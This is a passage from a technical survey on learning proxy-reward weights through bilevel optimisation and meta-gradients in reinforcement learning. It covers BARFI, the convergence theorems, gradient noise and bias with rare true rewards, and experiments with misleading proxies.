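When the update is the gradient of an inner objective, $M$ is minus that objective's Hessian, its matrix of second derivatives. For a single weight $z$, $A$ is the proxy's policy gradient $g_f$, and the result is the one-step formula with $M^{-1}$ in place of the step size $\alpha$. The inverse is large in directions where the inner objective is nearly flat, because a small push there moves the trained policy far.

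This makes a large difference in the two-action task, where action A earns a true reward of 0.1 and the proxy pays 1 for action B. With an entropy bonus, $M=\tau p(1-p)$, which cancels one of the two small factors in the one-step meta-gradient and leaves

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=-\frac{0.1\,p(1-p)}{\tau}.$$

If the finished policy at $z=1$ still picks A 1% of the time (a temperature of about 0.196), the derivative is about $-0.005$, roughly 500 times the one-step value with a step size of 1.

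### How BARFI approximates it

A policy with 10,000 parameters has an $M$ with 100 million entries, and inverting it directly would take on the order of a trillion operations. Gupta and colleagues avoid forming the matrix. They replace the inverse with a Neumann series, the matrix version of the geometric series:

$$M^{-1}=\eta\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}(I-\eta M)^i,$$

which converges if $M$'s eigenvalues are positive and $\eta$ is small enough. The calculation starts from the vector $g_r$, multiplies it repeatedly by $I-\eta M$ and adds up the results. Each multiplication needs only the product of $M$ with a vector, which automatic differentiation can compute by differentiating the inner product of that vector with $\Delta$. The same trick handles the final multiplication by $A$. Memory and computation then grow in proportion to the number of parameters, not its square or cube.

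The number of terms matters a great deal. Gupta and colleagues' main experiments used five multiplications, so six terms, with $\eta$ at 0.0005 or 0.001. In a direction where $M$ has eigenvalue $m$, six terms give $[1-(1-\eta m)^6]/m$ instead of $1/m$. At $\eta=0.0005$ and $m=1$, that is only 0.3% of the true value, and $m$ has to be about 640 for the sum to reach 90% of it. Curvature scales with the rewards, which reach 100 in one of their tasks, so $m$ may be that large in some directions. In directions where $m$ is much smaller, the series multiplies by about $6\eta$ whatever the exact value of $m$, and the result is close to a one-step meta-gradient computed at the end of inner training.

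Differentiating through six plain gradient steps of size $\eta$, starting from the converged policy, gives exactly the same sum. The full formula describes the effect of complete training, but the truncated version covers only six small steps, so it could reintroduce the short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found.

BARFI begins with a warm-up of 30 to 150 episodes, depending on the task, in which the agent trains on the plain sum of the true reward and the proxy. Each later round has four steps:

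1. Collect three new episodes with the current policy and use their true rewards to estimate $g_r$.
2. Estimate $M$ and $A$ from stored episodes, and update the reward parameters.
3. Add the new episodes to the store.
4. Run 15 policy updates on stored episodes, starting from the previous round's policy.

The policy may not converge in fifteen updates, in which case $\Delta$ isn't zero and the formula is only approximate. Gupta and colleagues point out that the error is bounded if training ends close to the fixed point. A small change in the reward should also move the fixed point only slightly, so the old policy is a good place to start.

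Reusing stored episodes reduces interaction with the environment, but it changes the inner problem because BARFI doesn't correct for the data coming from older policies. If half the stored actions in the two-action task are A and half are B, the uncorrected update at $z=1$ settles at $p=1/11$, whereas a policy that maximised the shaped reward would never pick A. The derivative also treats the stored episodes as fixed, so it omits the sampling correction, which accounted for all of the proxy's benefit in the key-and-door example.

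### Unrolling the whole path

Gupta and colleagues also built a version called BARFI unrolled, which differentiates through every inner update. It doesn't assume convergence, so it gives the right derivative for a policy whose training stopped early. However, it has to store every intermediate step until the backward pass. In tests on a simulated running robot, memory and computation both grew with the number of inner updates, and Gupta and colleagues don't recommend this version.

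For an inner loop of 15 updates and a small network, unrolling needs little storage, and it avoids both the convergence assumption and the inverse. The implicit gradient is better when inner training takes thousands of updates, because it doesn't require a record of how the policy reached its final parameters. However, the policy must be close to a stationary point.

### Why ignoring the proxy is always a solution

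Setting the proxy's weight to zero always gives the best true return if the inner level is exact. The implicit gradient has a counterpart to this fact. At an unregularised optimum of the shaped return, the two policy gradients must cancel, so $g_r=-z\,g_f$. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=-z\;g_f^{\top}M^{-1}g_f.$$

At a strict maximum $M$ is positive definite, so the last product is never negative. The exact derivative can therefore only move the weight toward zero, whether the proxy is helpful or harmful. Once training is complete, a proxy can no longer speed it up, and any remaining disagreement with the true reward does damage.

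The derivative is often zero, so it gives no direction for adjusting the weight. As Gupta and colleagues note, a small change in the reward usually leaves the optimal policy unchanged. In the two-action task without an entropy bonus, the fully trained policy earns 0.1 at every weight below 0.1 and 0 at every weight above it, so the derivative is zero on both sides of the jump.

Their remedy is to regularise the policy, with an entropy bonus or a penalty on the squared size of its parameters, so that it changes smoothly with the reward. Regularisation also allows a useful proxy to improve the policy. If the proxy in the two-action task rewarded A instead of B, a larger weight would offset the entropy bonus and make the policy choose A more often, so the derivative would be positive.

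BARFI's penalty on the discount factor also favours keeping a good proxy at the outer level. The outer objective is $J-\lambda\gamma_{\text{in}}$, where $\gamma_{\text{in}}$ is the learned discount factor for inner training and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. Gupta and colleagues considered penalising sparse rewards directly, but a reward of $-1$ on every step before the goal is dense and does not indicate the right direction.

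In the corridor from the first section, an agent with $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0$ considers only its next reward. With the true reward alone, it learns nothing until it stands beside the goal, but with a bonus for each step nearer, it can learn to walk the whole way. With a discount factor of 0.99, using the proxy at a small weight leads to the same optimal return as using no proxy, so the two options differ only in the penalty. Heavy discounting also makes the proxy less dangerous, because below a discount factor of about 0.618, pacing in front of the goal is worth less than entering it, whatever positive weight the proxy has.

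In principle, a short horizon need not bias the policy update. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, some reward with $\gamma_{\text{in}}=0$ produces exactly the unbiased policy-gradient update for the true return. That reward is the long-run value of each action, multiplied by a ratio that corrects for how often the policy visits it under discounting. The reward changes whenever the policy does, and they don't prove that the outer level would find it.

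The penalty can also outweigh a higher true return. In one experiment, the reward for success was 1 and $\lambda$ was 0.25. Under this objective, a policy with a true return of 0.8 and no look-ahead scores 0.8, while a policy with a perfect return and a discount factor of 0.99 scores about 0.75.

### The first theorem and its assumptions

BARFI has no convergence theorem for its outer level, and Gupta and colleagues assume that the inner algorithm converges. At about the same time, Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) gave an early analysis of the two-level problem in *PARL*. Their main application is learning a reward from people's comparisons of behaviour, but the outer objective can be any score of the finished policy's episodes, including the true return.

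Their algorithm takes $K$ policy-gradient steps, then updates the reward parameters with the implicit gradient, inverse Hessian included. After $T$ outer updates,

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert\nabla_\phi J(\theta^*(\phi_t))\big\rVert^2\le\frac{C}{T}$$

for some constant $C$. In other words, the average squared gradient shrinks at least as fast as $1/T$, and the search approaches a stationary point, where small changes in the reward parameters make no difference to first order. Such a point may be a global maximum, a local one or a plateau.

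The paper's abstract calls this sample complexity, but $T$ counts outer updates. Chakraborty and colleagues assume that an oracle supplies every derivative exactly, so the theorem does not bound the number of episodes and needs no assumption about the variance of returns.

The assumptions about the inner level are also strong. The policy must have a unique optimum, the Hessian's eigenvalues must be bounded away from zero, and the return must satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition. The PL condition requires the squared gradient norm to be at least a fixed multiple of the gap to the best value, so gradient ascent can stall only at a global maximum. Chakraborty and colleagues state that common policy parameterisations satisfy this condition, but Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) state in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* that they don't.

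The two-action task supports the second view. As the probability of A approaches zero, the gap to the best return approaches 0.1 while the gradient vanishes, so no fixed multiple of the gradient's norm bounds the gap. The eigenvalue condition also excludes the usual softmax policy with one parameter per action, because adding the same number to all the parameters of a state leaves the policy unchanged, which gives the Hessian a zero eigenvalue.

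The Hessian formula in *PARL* also omits a term. It averages the second derivatives of the log-probabilities, weighted by reward, but leaves out the product of first derivatives that accounts for the policy's effect on which episodes occur. When the policy in the two-action task picks A 10% of the time, the second derivative of the true return is 0.0072, but the formula gives $-0.0009$, so an implementation that followed it could get the sign of the curvature wrong.

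### Gradients without second derivatives

The 2026 papers avoid the Hessian in two ways. The first starts from a small perturbation. Train one policy, $\theta_0$, on the regularised shaped return, and a second, $\theta_c$, on the same objective plus a small multiple $c$ of the true return. Then

$$\frac{dJ}{dz}\approx\frac{J_f(\theta_c)-J_f(\theta_0)}{c}.$$

The extra emphasis on true return shifts the policy by about $c\,M^{-1}g_r$, which changes the proxy return by about $c\,g_f^{\top}M^{-1}g_r$. This is the implicit gradient times $c$, obtained without computing a second derivative. The weight should go up if slightly more emphasis on true return makes the fully trained policy collect more proxy reward, and down if it makes the policy collect less.

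Zeng and colleagues build on this idea, known as a penalty reformulation, in an actor-critic algorithm, which trains a policy alongside an estimate of its returns. Earlier penalty methods for reinforcement learning retrained the policy before each outer update, but this one updates the policy, value estimates and reward parameters together in a single loop, at different speeds. The entropy bonus can stay fixed or decay to zero. If it decays, the learned policy approaches the most random of the optimal policies. Zeng and colleagues list reward shaping as an application, but they test the algorithm on a grid task and a small language model.

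The theorem applies when the sets of states and actions are finite and rewards lie between 0 and 1. It also requires sufficient exploration, the paper's term for every state having some chance of being the starting state and every policy continuing to reach every state. The corridor meets neither condition, since each episode starts ten cells from the goal and an agent that paces in front of the goal never goes back to the start. Starting episodes uniformly across the corridor would satisfy the first condition, but one episode in ten would begin beside the goal and the true reward would no longer be rare.

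The second way round the Hessian uses the known form of the optimal policy. With an entropy bonus and no limit on what the policy can represent, the best policy is a Boltzmann policy, in which each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its value divided by $\tau$. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, differentiate this expression directly. For a fixed proxy with one weight, their formula reduces to

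$$\frac{dJ}{dz}=\frac{1}{\tau}\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,A_r(s,a)\,A_f(s,a),$$

with $\mu$ the discounted frequency of each state and action under the finished policy, and $A_r$ and $A_f$ their advantages for the true reward and the proxy. Unlike Devidze's one-step formula, this one doesn't square the frequency, which gives the outer level a better chance of noticing a proxy that misleads in rarely visited states, provided the agent can estimate the advantages there.

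The algorithm estimates advantages under the proxy reward with a variant of Q-learning. It allows continuous states and actions. Real policy networks can't represent every Boltzmann policy, so the method assumes that the best policy available is close to a Boltzmann policy. The mismatch leaves an error in the outer gradient. Saxena and colleagues also drop the assumption of a unique inner optimum and a PL condition on the outer objective that the best earlier result needed.

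The same three researchers, Gaur, Saxena and Aggarwal, also worked on the paired-policy method in *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In practice, dividing by a small $c$ magnifies sampling noise. With $c=0.01$ and independent episodes for the two policies, the noise in the estimated derivative is about 140 times that in a single return estimate. To reduce this noise, they evaluate both policies on the same suitably weighted episodes, so most of it cancels and the rest shrinks along with $c$.

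They also give a counterexample to the PL condition, in which the action probabilities are smooth and positive and the value function is exactly representable, yet the policy gradient vanishes at a suboptimal policy. They prove the curvature they need for particular neural networks near a fixed reference policy, rather than assuming the condition. This curvature comes from a sufficiently strong penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's action probabilities are from the reference. The critic must be able to represent the regularised values, and its features must vary enough in the data to identify its parameters.

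The guarantee concerns the best policy within that neighbourhood, which may not be the best policy overall. The iterates stay inside the neighbourhood with high probability. If they fail a safety check, the algorithm stops and returns the initial reward parameters, so a misleading proxy could keep its original bad weight.

The theorems' sample requirements, ignoring logarithmic factors, are as follows, with $\varepsilon$ as the target for the squared outer gradient.

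| Result | Inner level | Order of samples |
|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | PL condition, unique optimum, exact derivatives | None given; $\varepsilon^{-1}$ outer updates |
| Zeng and colleagues, fixed entropy bonus | Finite states and actions, sufficient exploration | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ |
| Zeng and colleagues, entropy bonus decaying to zero | The same | $\varepsilon^{-10}$ |
| Saxena and colleagues | Fixed entropy bonus, policy close to Boltzmann | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |
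| Gaur and colleagues | Fixed KL penalty, finite actions, policy near the reference | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ |

Reducing $\varepsilon$ tenfold multiplies the required samples by 100 at order $\varepsilon^{-2}$, by 1,000 at order $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and by ten billion at order $\varepsilon^{-10}$. The $\varepsilon^{-10}$ order is for the guarantee that covers the original task, without a permanent entropy bonus. These are upper bounds on scaling, and their constants depend on the task, so they don't predict how many episodes a particular agent needs.

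None of the 2026 theorems requires returns with especially low variance. Bounded rewards or losses keep the variance finite, and a reward that is almost always zero can be bounded as easily as a dense one. The theorems' constants hide the effect of rare rewards on the error in an estimated gradient.

### What a stationary point allows

All of these theorems concern stationary points of the outer problem, and none guarantees a global optimum. This matters when the proxy is misleading, because a bad weight can be almost stationary.

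In the two-action task with $z=1$ and a temperature of 0.1, the finished policy picks the good action about 0.012% of the time, and its true return is close to zero. The derivative of that return with respect to the weight is about $-0.00012$, and its square is about $1.5\times10^{-8}$. With $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$, the starting weight already meets the target, even though the policy almost always picks the action the proxy favors. At the break-even weight of 0.1, where the policy is right half the time, the derivative is $-0.25$. A small gradient is therefore poor evidence that the outer level has corrected for the proxy.

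The derivative still has the right sign, so exact gradient steps would eventually bring the weight down. The number of steps depends heavily on the regularisation temperature. With an outer step size of 1 and complete inner training each time, going from $z=1$ to 0.1 takes about 39 updates at a temperature of 1, about 810 at 0.1 and about 1.6 million at 0.05. At a temperature of 1, however, the policy picks the good action only 52% of the time even without the proxy, and the weight has to become strongly negative before the policy picks that action reliably.

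A schedule that starts with a large entropy bonus and reduces it could correct the weight quickly and still produce a good final policy. The decaying version of Zeng and colleagues' algorithm uses such a schedule, but their theorem doesn't establish that the weight escapes before the bonus becomes small. Without any bonus, $z=1$ is exactly stationary in this task, because the fully trained policy is the same at every nearby weight.

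So none of these results implies a bound on the final weight of a misleading proxy. They show that, under their assumptions, the procedure doesn't diverge or cycle forever among rewards with large gradients, and the later ones limit the number of samples this takes. Whether the weight falls has to be tested by experiment. In Gupta and colleagues' tests with misleading proxies, BARFI mostly kept performance high.

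### How the survey classes these methods

Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey separates methods that preserve the right optimum from methods that merely check their results against it. It has five classes of guarantee:

- exact preservation of the optimal policy;
- exact recovery of it in the limit;
- some other formal result, such as a convergence theorem;
- adjustment against measured performance, without any such theorem;
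- no guarantee and no such adjustment.

LIRPG, BiPaRS and BARFI are all in the fourth class. The algorithms covered by the theorems from 2023 to 2026 would probably be in the third class under the same definitions, because reaching a stationary point neither preserves the optimal policy nor recovers it.

Among the methods that add a reward and revise it during training, Bahrpeyma found none that both uses measured return to choose its shaping and preserves exact optimality. He presents this as a pattern in the papers he reviewed, not as proof that the combination is impossible. He considers learning a potential the design most likely to achieve both, since whatever the algorithm learns would then have a form that preserves optimality.

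Potential-based shaping would be difficult to combine with the gradients described here. It doesn't change the optimal policy, with or without an entropy bonus, so the true return of a fully trained policy has zero derivative with respect to the potential. An outer level could learn a useful potential only by scoring something that happens before training finishes, such as how quickly the agent improves.

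## What rare and noisy true returns do to the weight's gradient

Rare true rewards can spoil a sampled meta-gradient in several ways. A batch of episodes may contain no true reward, which leaves the outer level with no signal. The worse action may collect more of the true reward by luck, but averaging over many batches removes this noise. The estimate may also be biased, meaning wrong on average, and averaging over more batches of the same kind does not correct that.

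The two-action task can show the size of each problem. As before, the figures for it are calculations, not published results.

### Batches without a success

In that task, action A yields a true reward of 0.1 on average, action B yields none, and the proxy gives a reward of 1 for B. Suppose A's average comes from a reward of 1 with probability 0.1. A policy that picks A half the time then succeeds in 5% of episodes, and a batch of ten contains no success with probability $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. Every true return in such a batch is zero, so the estimated gradient of the true return is zero. The weight does not change, but the policy still does, because the proxy gives some reward in almost every batch.

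| Probability of A | Success rate per episode | Chance of no success in ten episodes | Episodes for a 95% chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 60% | 59 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 90% | 299 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 99% | 2,995 |

The last column is roughly 3 divided by the success rate. BARFI, the implicit-gradient algorithm, estimates the true gradient from only three new episodes per round. With a 5% success rate, 86% of those rounds would have no signal.

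These gaps matter because the weight has to come down before the policy stops trying A. With exact gradients, an outer step size of 10 was enough to rescue a policy that started at $p=0.5$ and $z=1$. Suppose the policy still follows its exact gradient, but the outer level estimates the true gradient from ten fresh episodes per round. In about one run in six, the first five outer batches contain no success, so the weight is still 1 when the probability of A has dropped to 0.26. From there, exact gradients would need an outer step size above 15.6, so a run with a step size of 10 needs luck to recover. The outer estimate has almost no bias in this calculation, but some runs still fail because their first successes come too late.

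If every true return in a batch is zero, the batch can't show which way to move the weight, however it is processed. Either the agent has to reach the reward more often, which exploration bonuses are meant to achieve, or the designer has to decide in advance how to set the weight while the returns are all zero.

### Successes on the worse action

Now suppose B also succeeds sometimes, with probability 0.05 compared with 0.10 for A. An agent that tries each action 50 times expects five successes from A and 2.5 from B. The difference between the two observed success rates has a standard deviation of about 0.052, slightly more than the true difference of 0.05. The observed difference therefore has the wrong sign about 17% of the time, by the normal approximation. Because the proxy rewards B, a wrong sign raises the weight on a misleading proxy.

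To bring the chance of a wrong sign down to 2.5%, the agent has to try each action about

$$n\approx\frac{1.96^2\,(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)}{\delta^2}$$

times, where $\delta$ is the difference in average return and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two returns. Here that is about 210 tries of each action, which would include about 32 successes. If both success rates were ten times lower, it would be about 2,290 tries of each, with about 34 successes. So when one action is twice as good as the other, the outer level needs roughly 30 successes, however long they take to collect. A weight function with a separate value for each state needs a similar number for each state, unless it can share evidence between them.

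An agent that follows its own policy doesn't try the two actions equally often. The same reliability takes about 420 episodes at $p=0.5$. It takes about 1,460 at $p=0.1$ and about 13,900 at $p=0.01$, because almost all the uncertainty is then about A.

Subtracting a baseline from the return reduces this noise very little when rewards are rare. At $p=0.5$, the best baseline in this example is the average return, 0.075. It cuts the variance of the estimated gradient by less than 8%, because most of the noise comes from whether a given try happens to succeed, which no baseline can predict.

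A critic, a network trained to predict the true return from a state, can help more in longer tasks. If it has learned that episodes in which the agent enters a certain room usually succeed, entering the room counts as evidence even in episodes that end before the goal. The agent may enter the room far more often than it reaches the goal. But the critic can learn this only after enough successes, and its predictions have to hold for the updated policy. It also has to be trained on the true reward alone, because a critic trained on the shaped reward would bring the misleading proxy into the outer objective.

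Slower outer steps help only by allowing more updates before the weight has moved far. If a single estimate has mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, then $T$ updates of size $\beta$ move the weight by $\beta Tm$ on average, with a random error of about $\beta s\sqrt{T}$. The ratio of the two is $m\sqrt{T}/s$, whatever the step size. The benefit of more updates also assumes that the policy stays roughly the same in the meantime. In the two-action task the policy is moving towards B, so a slow outer level is steadier but may correct the weight too late. Larger batches avoid this problem if the policy is held fixed while they are collected, but each update then takes more true-reward episodes.

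Measurements from language-model training show a similar contrast between noise and bias. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (2026) compares sampled gradients with a reference gradient. For GRPO, a policy-gradient method that scores a group of answers to the same problem against one another, the error was mostly variance. The gradient from a self-distillation signal, in which the model acts as its own teacher, had low variance but diverged further from the reference as training went on. A proxy reward's gradient can likewise have low variance and still point the wrong way.

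### One batch for both levels

LIRPG saves episodes by using the same batch to update the policy and to score the update. To see what this does on average, let $R_i$ and $F_i$ be the true and proxy returns of episode $i$, and let $s_i$ be the gradient of the log-probability of its actions. The estimated gradients are

$$\hat g_r=\frac1n\sum_i R_i s_i,\qquad \hat g_f=\frac1n\sum_i F_i s_i.$$

Their inner product contains $n^2$ terms. Of these, $n(n-1)$ combine two different episodes, and each has the correct average, $g_r\cdot g_f$. The other $n$ combine an episode with itself. Therefore

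$$\mathbb{E}[\hat g_r\cdot\hat g_f]=g_r\cdot g_f+\frac1n\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[RF\lVert s\rVert^2\big]-g_r\cdot g_f\Big).$$

For small policy steps, the estimated meta-gradient is $\alpha$ times this. The term $\mathbb{E}[RF\lVert s\rVert^2]$ is positive if neither reward is ever negative and the two sometimes occur in the same episode, whether or not collecting the proxy contributed to the success.

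This can reverse the correction. Suppose the proxy reward is 5 for A and 6 for B in the version where B never succeeds. The difference between the two rewards is the same as before, so the proxy's expected gradient is unchanged and the weight should fall. At $p=0.5$ the correct inner product is $-0.00625$. With a reused batch of ten episodes, the average estimate is $+0.000625$, so on average the outer level raises the weight. With a reused batch of 100, the average estimate is about $-0.0056$, close to the correct value.

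Subtracting the average proxy return would remove this error, because the 5 is the same for both actions. It wouldn't remove every coincidence between the rewards. For example, some episodes may start close to the goal and so bring more of both rewards than average. A baseline that depends on the starting state would account for that if the agent has estimated it well.

A more general remedy is to score the updated policy on fresh episodes, as BiPaRS and Bonnet and colleagues do. If a simulator supplies the true reward, the extra episodes take only computing time. If the reward comes from a person's judgement or a laboratory test, each fresh episode needs its own label. If finding the gradient's sign reliably takes about 420 labelled episodes, 100 equally reliable updates would take 42,000.

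An alternative that needs only one batch is to leave out the $n$ self-pairings and divide the sum of the rest by $n(n-1)$. This gives an unbiased estimate of $g_r\cdot g_f$, but the algorithm has to compute each episode's gradient separately. The method is accurate only for small policy steps, since it evaluates the true gradient at the old policy.

In *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning*, Beikmohammadi, Khirirat and Magnússon (2026) separate the data further. Their agents learn a shared starting policy, which each agent then adapts to its own environment with one gradient step. They draw one batch for that step, another for the second derivatives and a third, from the adapted policy, for the outer gradient. Because the batches are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages, and sampling in the inner step is the only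 remaining source of bias. In their experiments, the batch for second derivatives had to be orders of magnitude larger than the other two. A one-step meta-gradient on a proxy weight doesn't need that batch, because the weight isn't a policy parameter and no second derivative appears.

### Noise inside the policy update

Even with fresh outer episodes, the policy update uses a sampled gradient, so the updated parameters are scattered around the point that an exact gradient step would reach. Because the true gradient is nonlinear in the parameters, its average over the scattered points differs from its value at the exact-step point. *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) calls this difference compositional bias.

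Whether this counts as bias depends on the target. Liu and colleagues compare the estimate with the meta-gradient of an agent that makes exact updates. Vuorio and colleagues instead target the average return of an agent that makes noisy updates, as every real agent does. For that agent, the one-step derivative with fresh outer episodes is already correct on average. The difference in targets also explains why the two papers give opposite advice about looking several updates ahead. Liu and colleagues recommend a better estimate of the expected Hessian, while Vuorio and colleagues prove that using such an estimate in the meta-gradient adds bias. A designer who wants to improve the agent actually being trained has more reason to use Vuorio and colleagues' target.

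If exact updates are the target, Liu and colleagues bound the compositional bias by a constant times

$$\big((1+\alpha c)^K-1\big)\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N},$$

where $K$ is the number of policy updates, $N$ the number of episodes per update, $\sigma$ the noise in a one-episode gradient and $c$ a limit on how fast the inner gradient changes. With $\alpha c=0.1$, the bracket is 0.1 for one update, 0.61 for five and 1.59 for ten. Each update inherits the error of the previous ones and adds its own.

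This bound is pessimistic for a single update. Beikmohammadi and colleagues prove that the bias falls as $1/N$ rather than $1/\sqrt N$, because errors in either direction cancel on average and only the effect of curvature remains. In the two-action task with $z=1$ and batches of ten, the bias is about 0.5% of the meta-gradient, whereas reusing the batch with the original proxy shrinks the estimate by about 10%. Separating the batches is therefore the more urgent fix if an agent makes only one update before scoring.

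Their analysis also shows why small biases matter in theory. Small outer steps average out the noise from the outer batch, so that batch can stay the same size however accurate the answer has to be. The inner batch, however, has to grow to reduce the bias. *Breaking the Bias Barrier in Concave Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem for agents that maximise a nonlinear function of several average returns. The error from cutting episodes short shrinks exponentially as the episodes get longer, but applying the function to sampled averages leaves a bias that depends on the number of samples. An outer objective that favoured consistent returns over a high average could have the same problem.

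Liu and colleagues tested the multi-step errors on LIRPG's learned rewards, in small random environments where they could compute the exact meta-gradient. With one policy update, ordinary automatic differentiation and a version with a better Hessian estimate correlated about equally well with the exact meta-gradient. With five updates, the correlation was low for the ordinary version and still fairly high for the other. More episodes improved both. The exact meta-gradient assumes exact policy updates, so the test doesn't show which version would work better for a learner whose updates are noisy.

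Their clearest evidence on batch size comes from a different problem, a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which one player differentiates through the other's next learning step. The method failed when it estimated that step from 128 samples and succeeded with 1,024. Reusing samples from earlier policies, with importance weights, also improved the results. This assumes the earlier policies were similar to the current one. If they weren't, a few old episodes can get very large importance weights and make the estimate noisy again.

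### Noise and short look-aheads

The short-horizon bias that Wu and colleagues found depends on noise and can be large. In their model problem, they trained on a 1,000-dimensional quadratic loss for 250 steps. A schedule of learning rates and momentum chosen to minimise the final loss reached an expected loss of 4.25. A schedule chosen to minimise the loss one step ahead reached 63.86, worse than the 42.19 from the best constant settings.

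Noise has a similar effect on a proxy weight. Let $\Sigma_f$ be the covariance of the proxy's estimated gradient and $H$ the Hessian of the true return. Noise in the proxy's gradient changes the expected true return after one update by approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\alpha^2z^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma_f).$$

Near a maximum of the true return, this is negative, so it pulls the weight towards zero even if the proxy points in a useful direction. Later training with smaller steps could average out the noise and keep the progress, but a one-step score doesn't measure that effect.

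Wu and colleagues also tried removing the noise artificially by using one minibatch for the whole look-ahead, but the learning rates became much too large and training became unstable. The method scored each update on the same data that had produced it, so the update looked better than it was. Reusing a batch of episodes at both levels has the same fault. They suggest larger batches, variance reduction or rescaling the parameters so that the loss is about equally steep in every direction. Each could in principle make a short look-ahead adequate, but they leave open whether existing optimisers can achieve this.

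Bonnet and colleagues showed experimentally that a longer look-ahead reduces short-horizon bias but adds noise. They trace part of the added noise to products of Hessians, which can magnify an early error at every later step. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* reports the same dilemma for neural networks that act as optimisers, whose training gradients were strongly biased with short look-aheads and exploded in size with long ones.

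Comparing the raw spreads of gradients can exaggerate the noise problem. *A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* points out that multiplying an estimator by a constant changes its variance but not its direction, and it normalises gradients before comparing them. In Bonnet and colleagues' Snake experiment, the ten-step meta-gradient had 23.5 times the spread of the one-step version. If each extra step adds a similar amount to the gradient, the signal is ten times as large, so the noise relative to the signal is only 2.35 times as large. Returns were lower at ten steps, which suggests that even this increase in relative noise was too much.

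Vuorio and colleagues measured the trade-off more directly on 30-action bandits, which are tasks with a single state. The outer level learned one learning rate for early updates and another for later ones. They compared each estimator with a precise numerical derivative at 25 points around the best setting. The unbiased estimator covered all of training and included the sampling correction. Its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of the uncorrected one-step estimator, partly because the one-step gradient was about a tenth of the correct size. Lengthening the look-ahead generally improved accuracy more, relative to the added variance, than strengthening the correction did. In a small gridworld, the correction seemed to help with short look-aheads but made learning very slow with long ones.

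### Why unbiased estimates get noisier with more data

*Biased Gradient Estimate with Drastic Variance Reduction for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Tang, 2021) proves that the variance of the standard unbiased estimate, which includes the sampling correction, can grow in proportion to the inner batch size $N$. The estimate multiplies the later policy's return by the sum of $N$ log-probability gradients, one for each inner episode. Each episode therefore gets credit for the whole later return, although it had only a small part in producing it.

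Tang's simplest example replaces episodes with $N$ draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The objective is the expected average of the draws, whose derivative with respect to $\mu$ is exactly 1. Working through the algebra, the unbiased estimate has variance

$$\frac{N\mu^2}{\sigma^2}+2.$$

With $\mu=\sigma=1$, the variance is 12 for ten draws and 1,002 for a thousand. This growth comes entirely from the constant $\mu$ in the average. Subtracting $\mu$ as a baseline reduces the variance to 2 at every sample size and keeps the estimate unbiased, so the growth in this example comes from the lack of a baseline rather than from unbiasedness itself.

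Tang's remedy replaces the later return with a linear approximation. Its bias is at most of order $1/\sqrt N$, and the variance from the inner samples falls as $1/N$. In a one-dimensional test, the approximation had a smaller total error than the unbiased estimate when $N$ was large, but a larger one when $N$ was small. It led to better learning in every higher-dimensional reinforcement learning task that Tang tried. The linear approximation is accurate only if the inner batch is large enough, and this condition is harder to meet when successes are rare.

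A learned critic can supply the baseline, but an agent with a single training run has usually trained its critic on the same inner episodes. Vuorio and colleagues show that the baseline then no longer averages out, because it is correlated with the log-probability gradients it multiplies. In a 3×3 maze, standard advantage estimates reduced the variance of the corrected meta-gradient but also biased it. Training the critic on separate episodes would avoid this but require more true-reward data. A one-step meta-gradient is unaffected because its sampling correction is zero.

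### Bounds and priors on the weight

A designer can also cap the weight to limit the damage when the outer level has little information. In the corridor, a cap of 0.02 keeps the optimal policy walking to the goal, even if every meta-gradient has the wrong sign. Setting a cap requires no true-reward episodes, but the designer must know roughly the weight at which the proxy becomes misleading, which depends on the scales of both rewards and on the discount factor. If the cap is too low, the proxy may be too weak to be useful.

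A softer option is a prior, which subtracts $\kappa z^2/2$ from the outer objective. This adds $-\kappa z$ to the gradient at each update, so the weight decays towards zero unless true returns support it. In the original two-action task with an outer step size of 1, exact meta-gradients alone left the weight at about 0.94 and the agent stuck on B. With $\kappa=0.01$, the penalty by itself brings the weight below the break-even value of 0.1 after about 230 rounds. At that point the policy picks A only 1.7% of the time, but the true reward outweighs the proxy from then on, and A is back at 50% after about 1,000 rounds.

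This recovery requires the inner level to keep receiving some true reward. It also has a drawback when the proxy is good. If the proxy rewarded A instead of B, the meta-gradient would never exceed 0.00625, and the same penalty would pull any weight above 0.625 back down. In the corridor, the weight could decay almost to zero before the agent first reached the goal. A prior centred on a positive weight would keep the proxy active there, but it would also keep a misleading proxy's weight near that value for as long as the true returns gave no signal.

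## Experiments with deliberately misleading proxies

The most direct test of a learned weight is to give an agent a proxy that the experimenter knows is bad. Hu and colleagues did this for BiPaRS, which learns a weight for each state and action. Gupta and colleagues did it for BARFI, which also learns a free reward term and a weight on the true reward. Both papers used simulated tasks where good and bad proxies are easy to build, and both report that the learned reward largely overcame the bad ones. How far these results apply to tasks with rare and noisy returns depends on how often the true reward arrived in the experiments and how each proxy misled the agent.

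### Cartpole with a helpful proxy and its opposite

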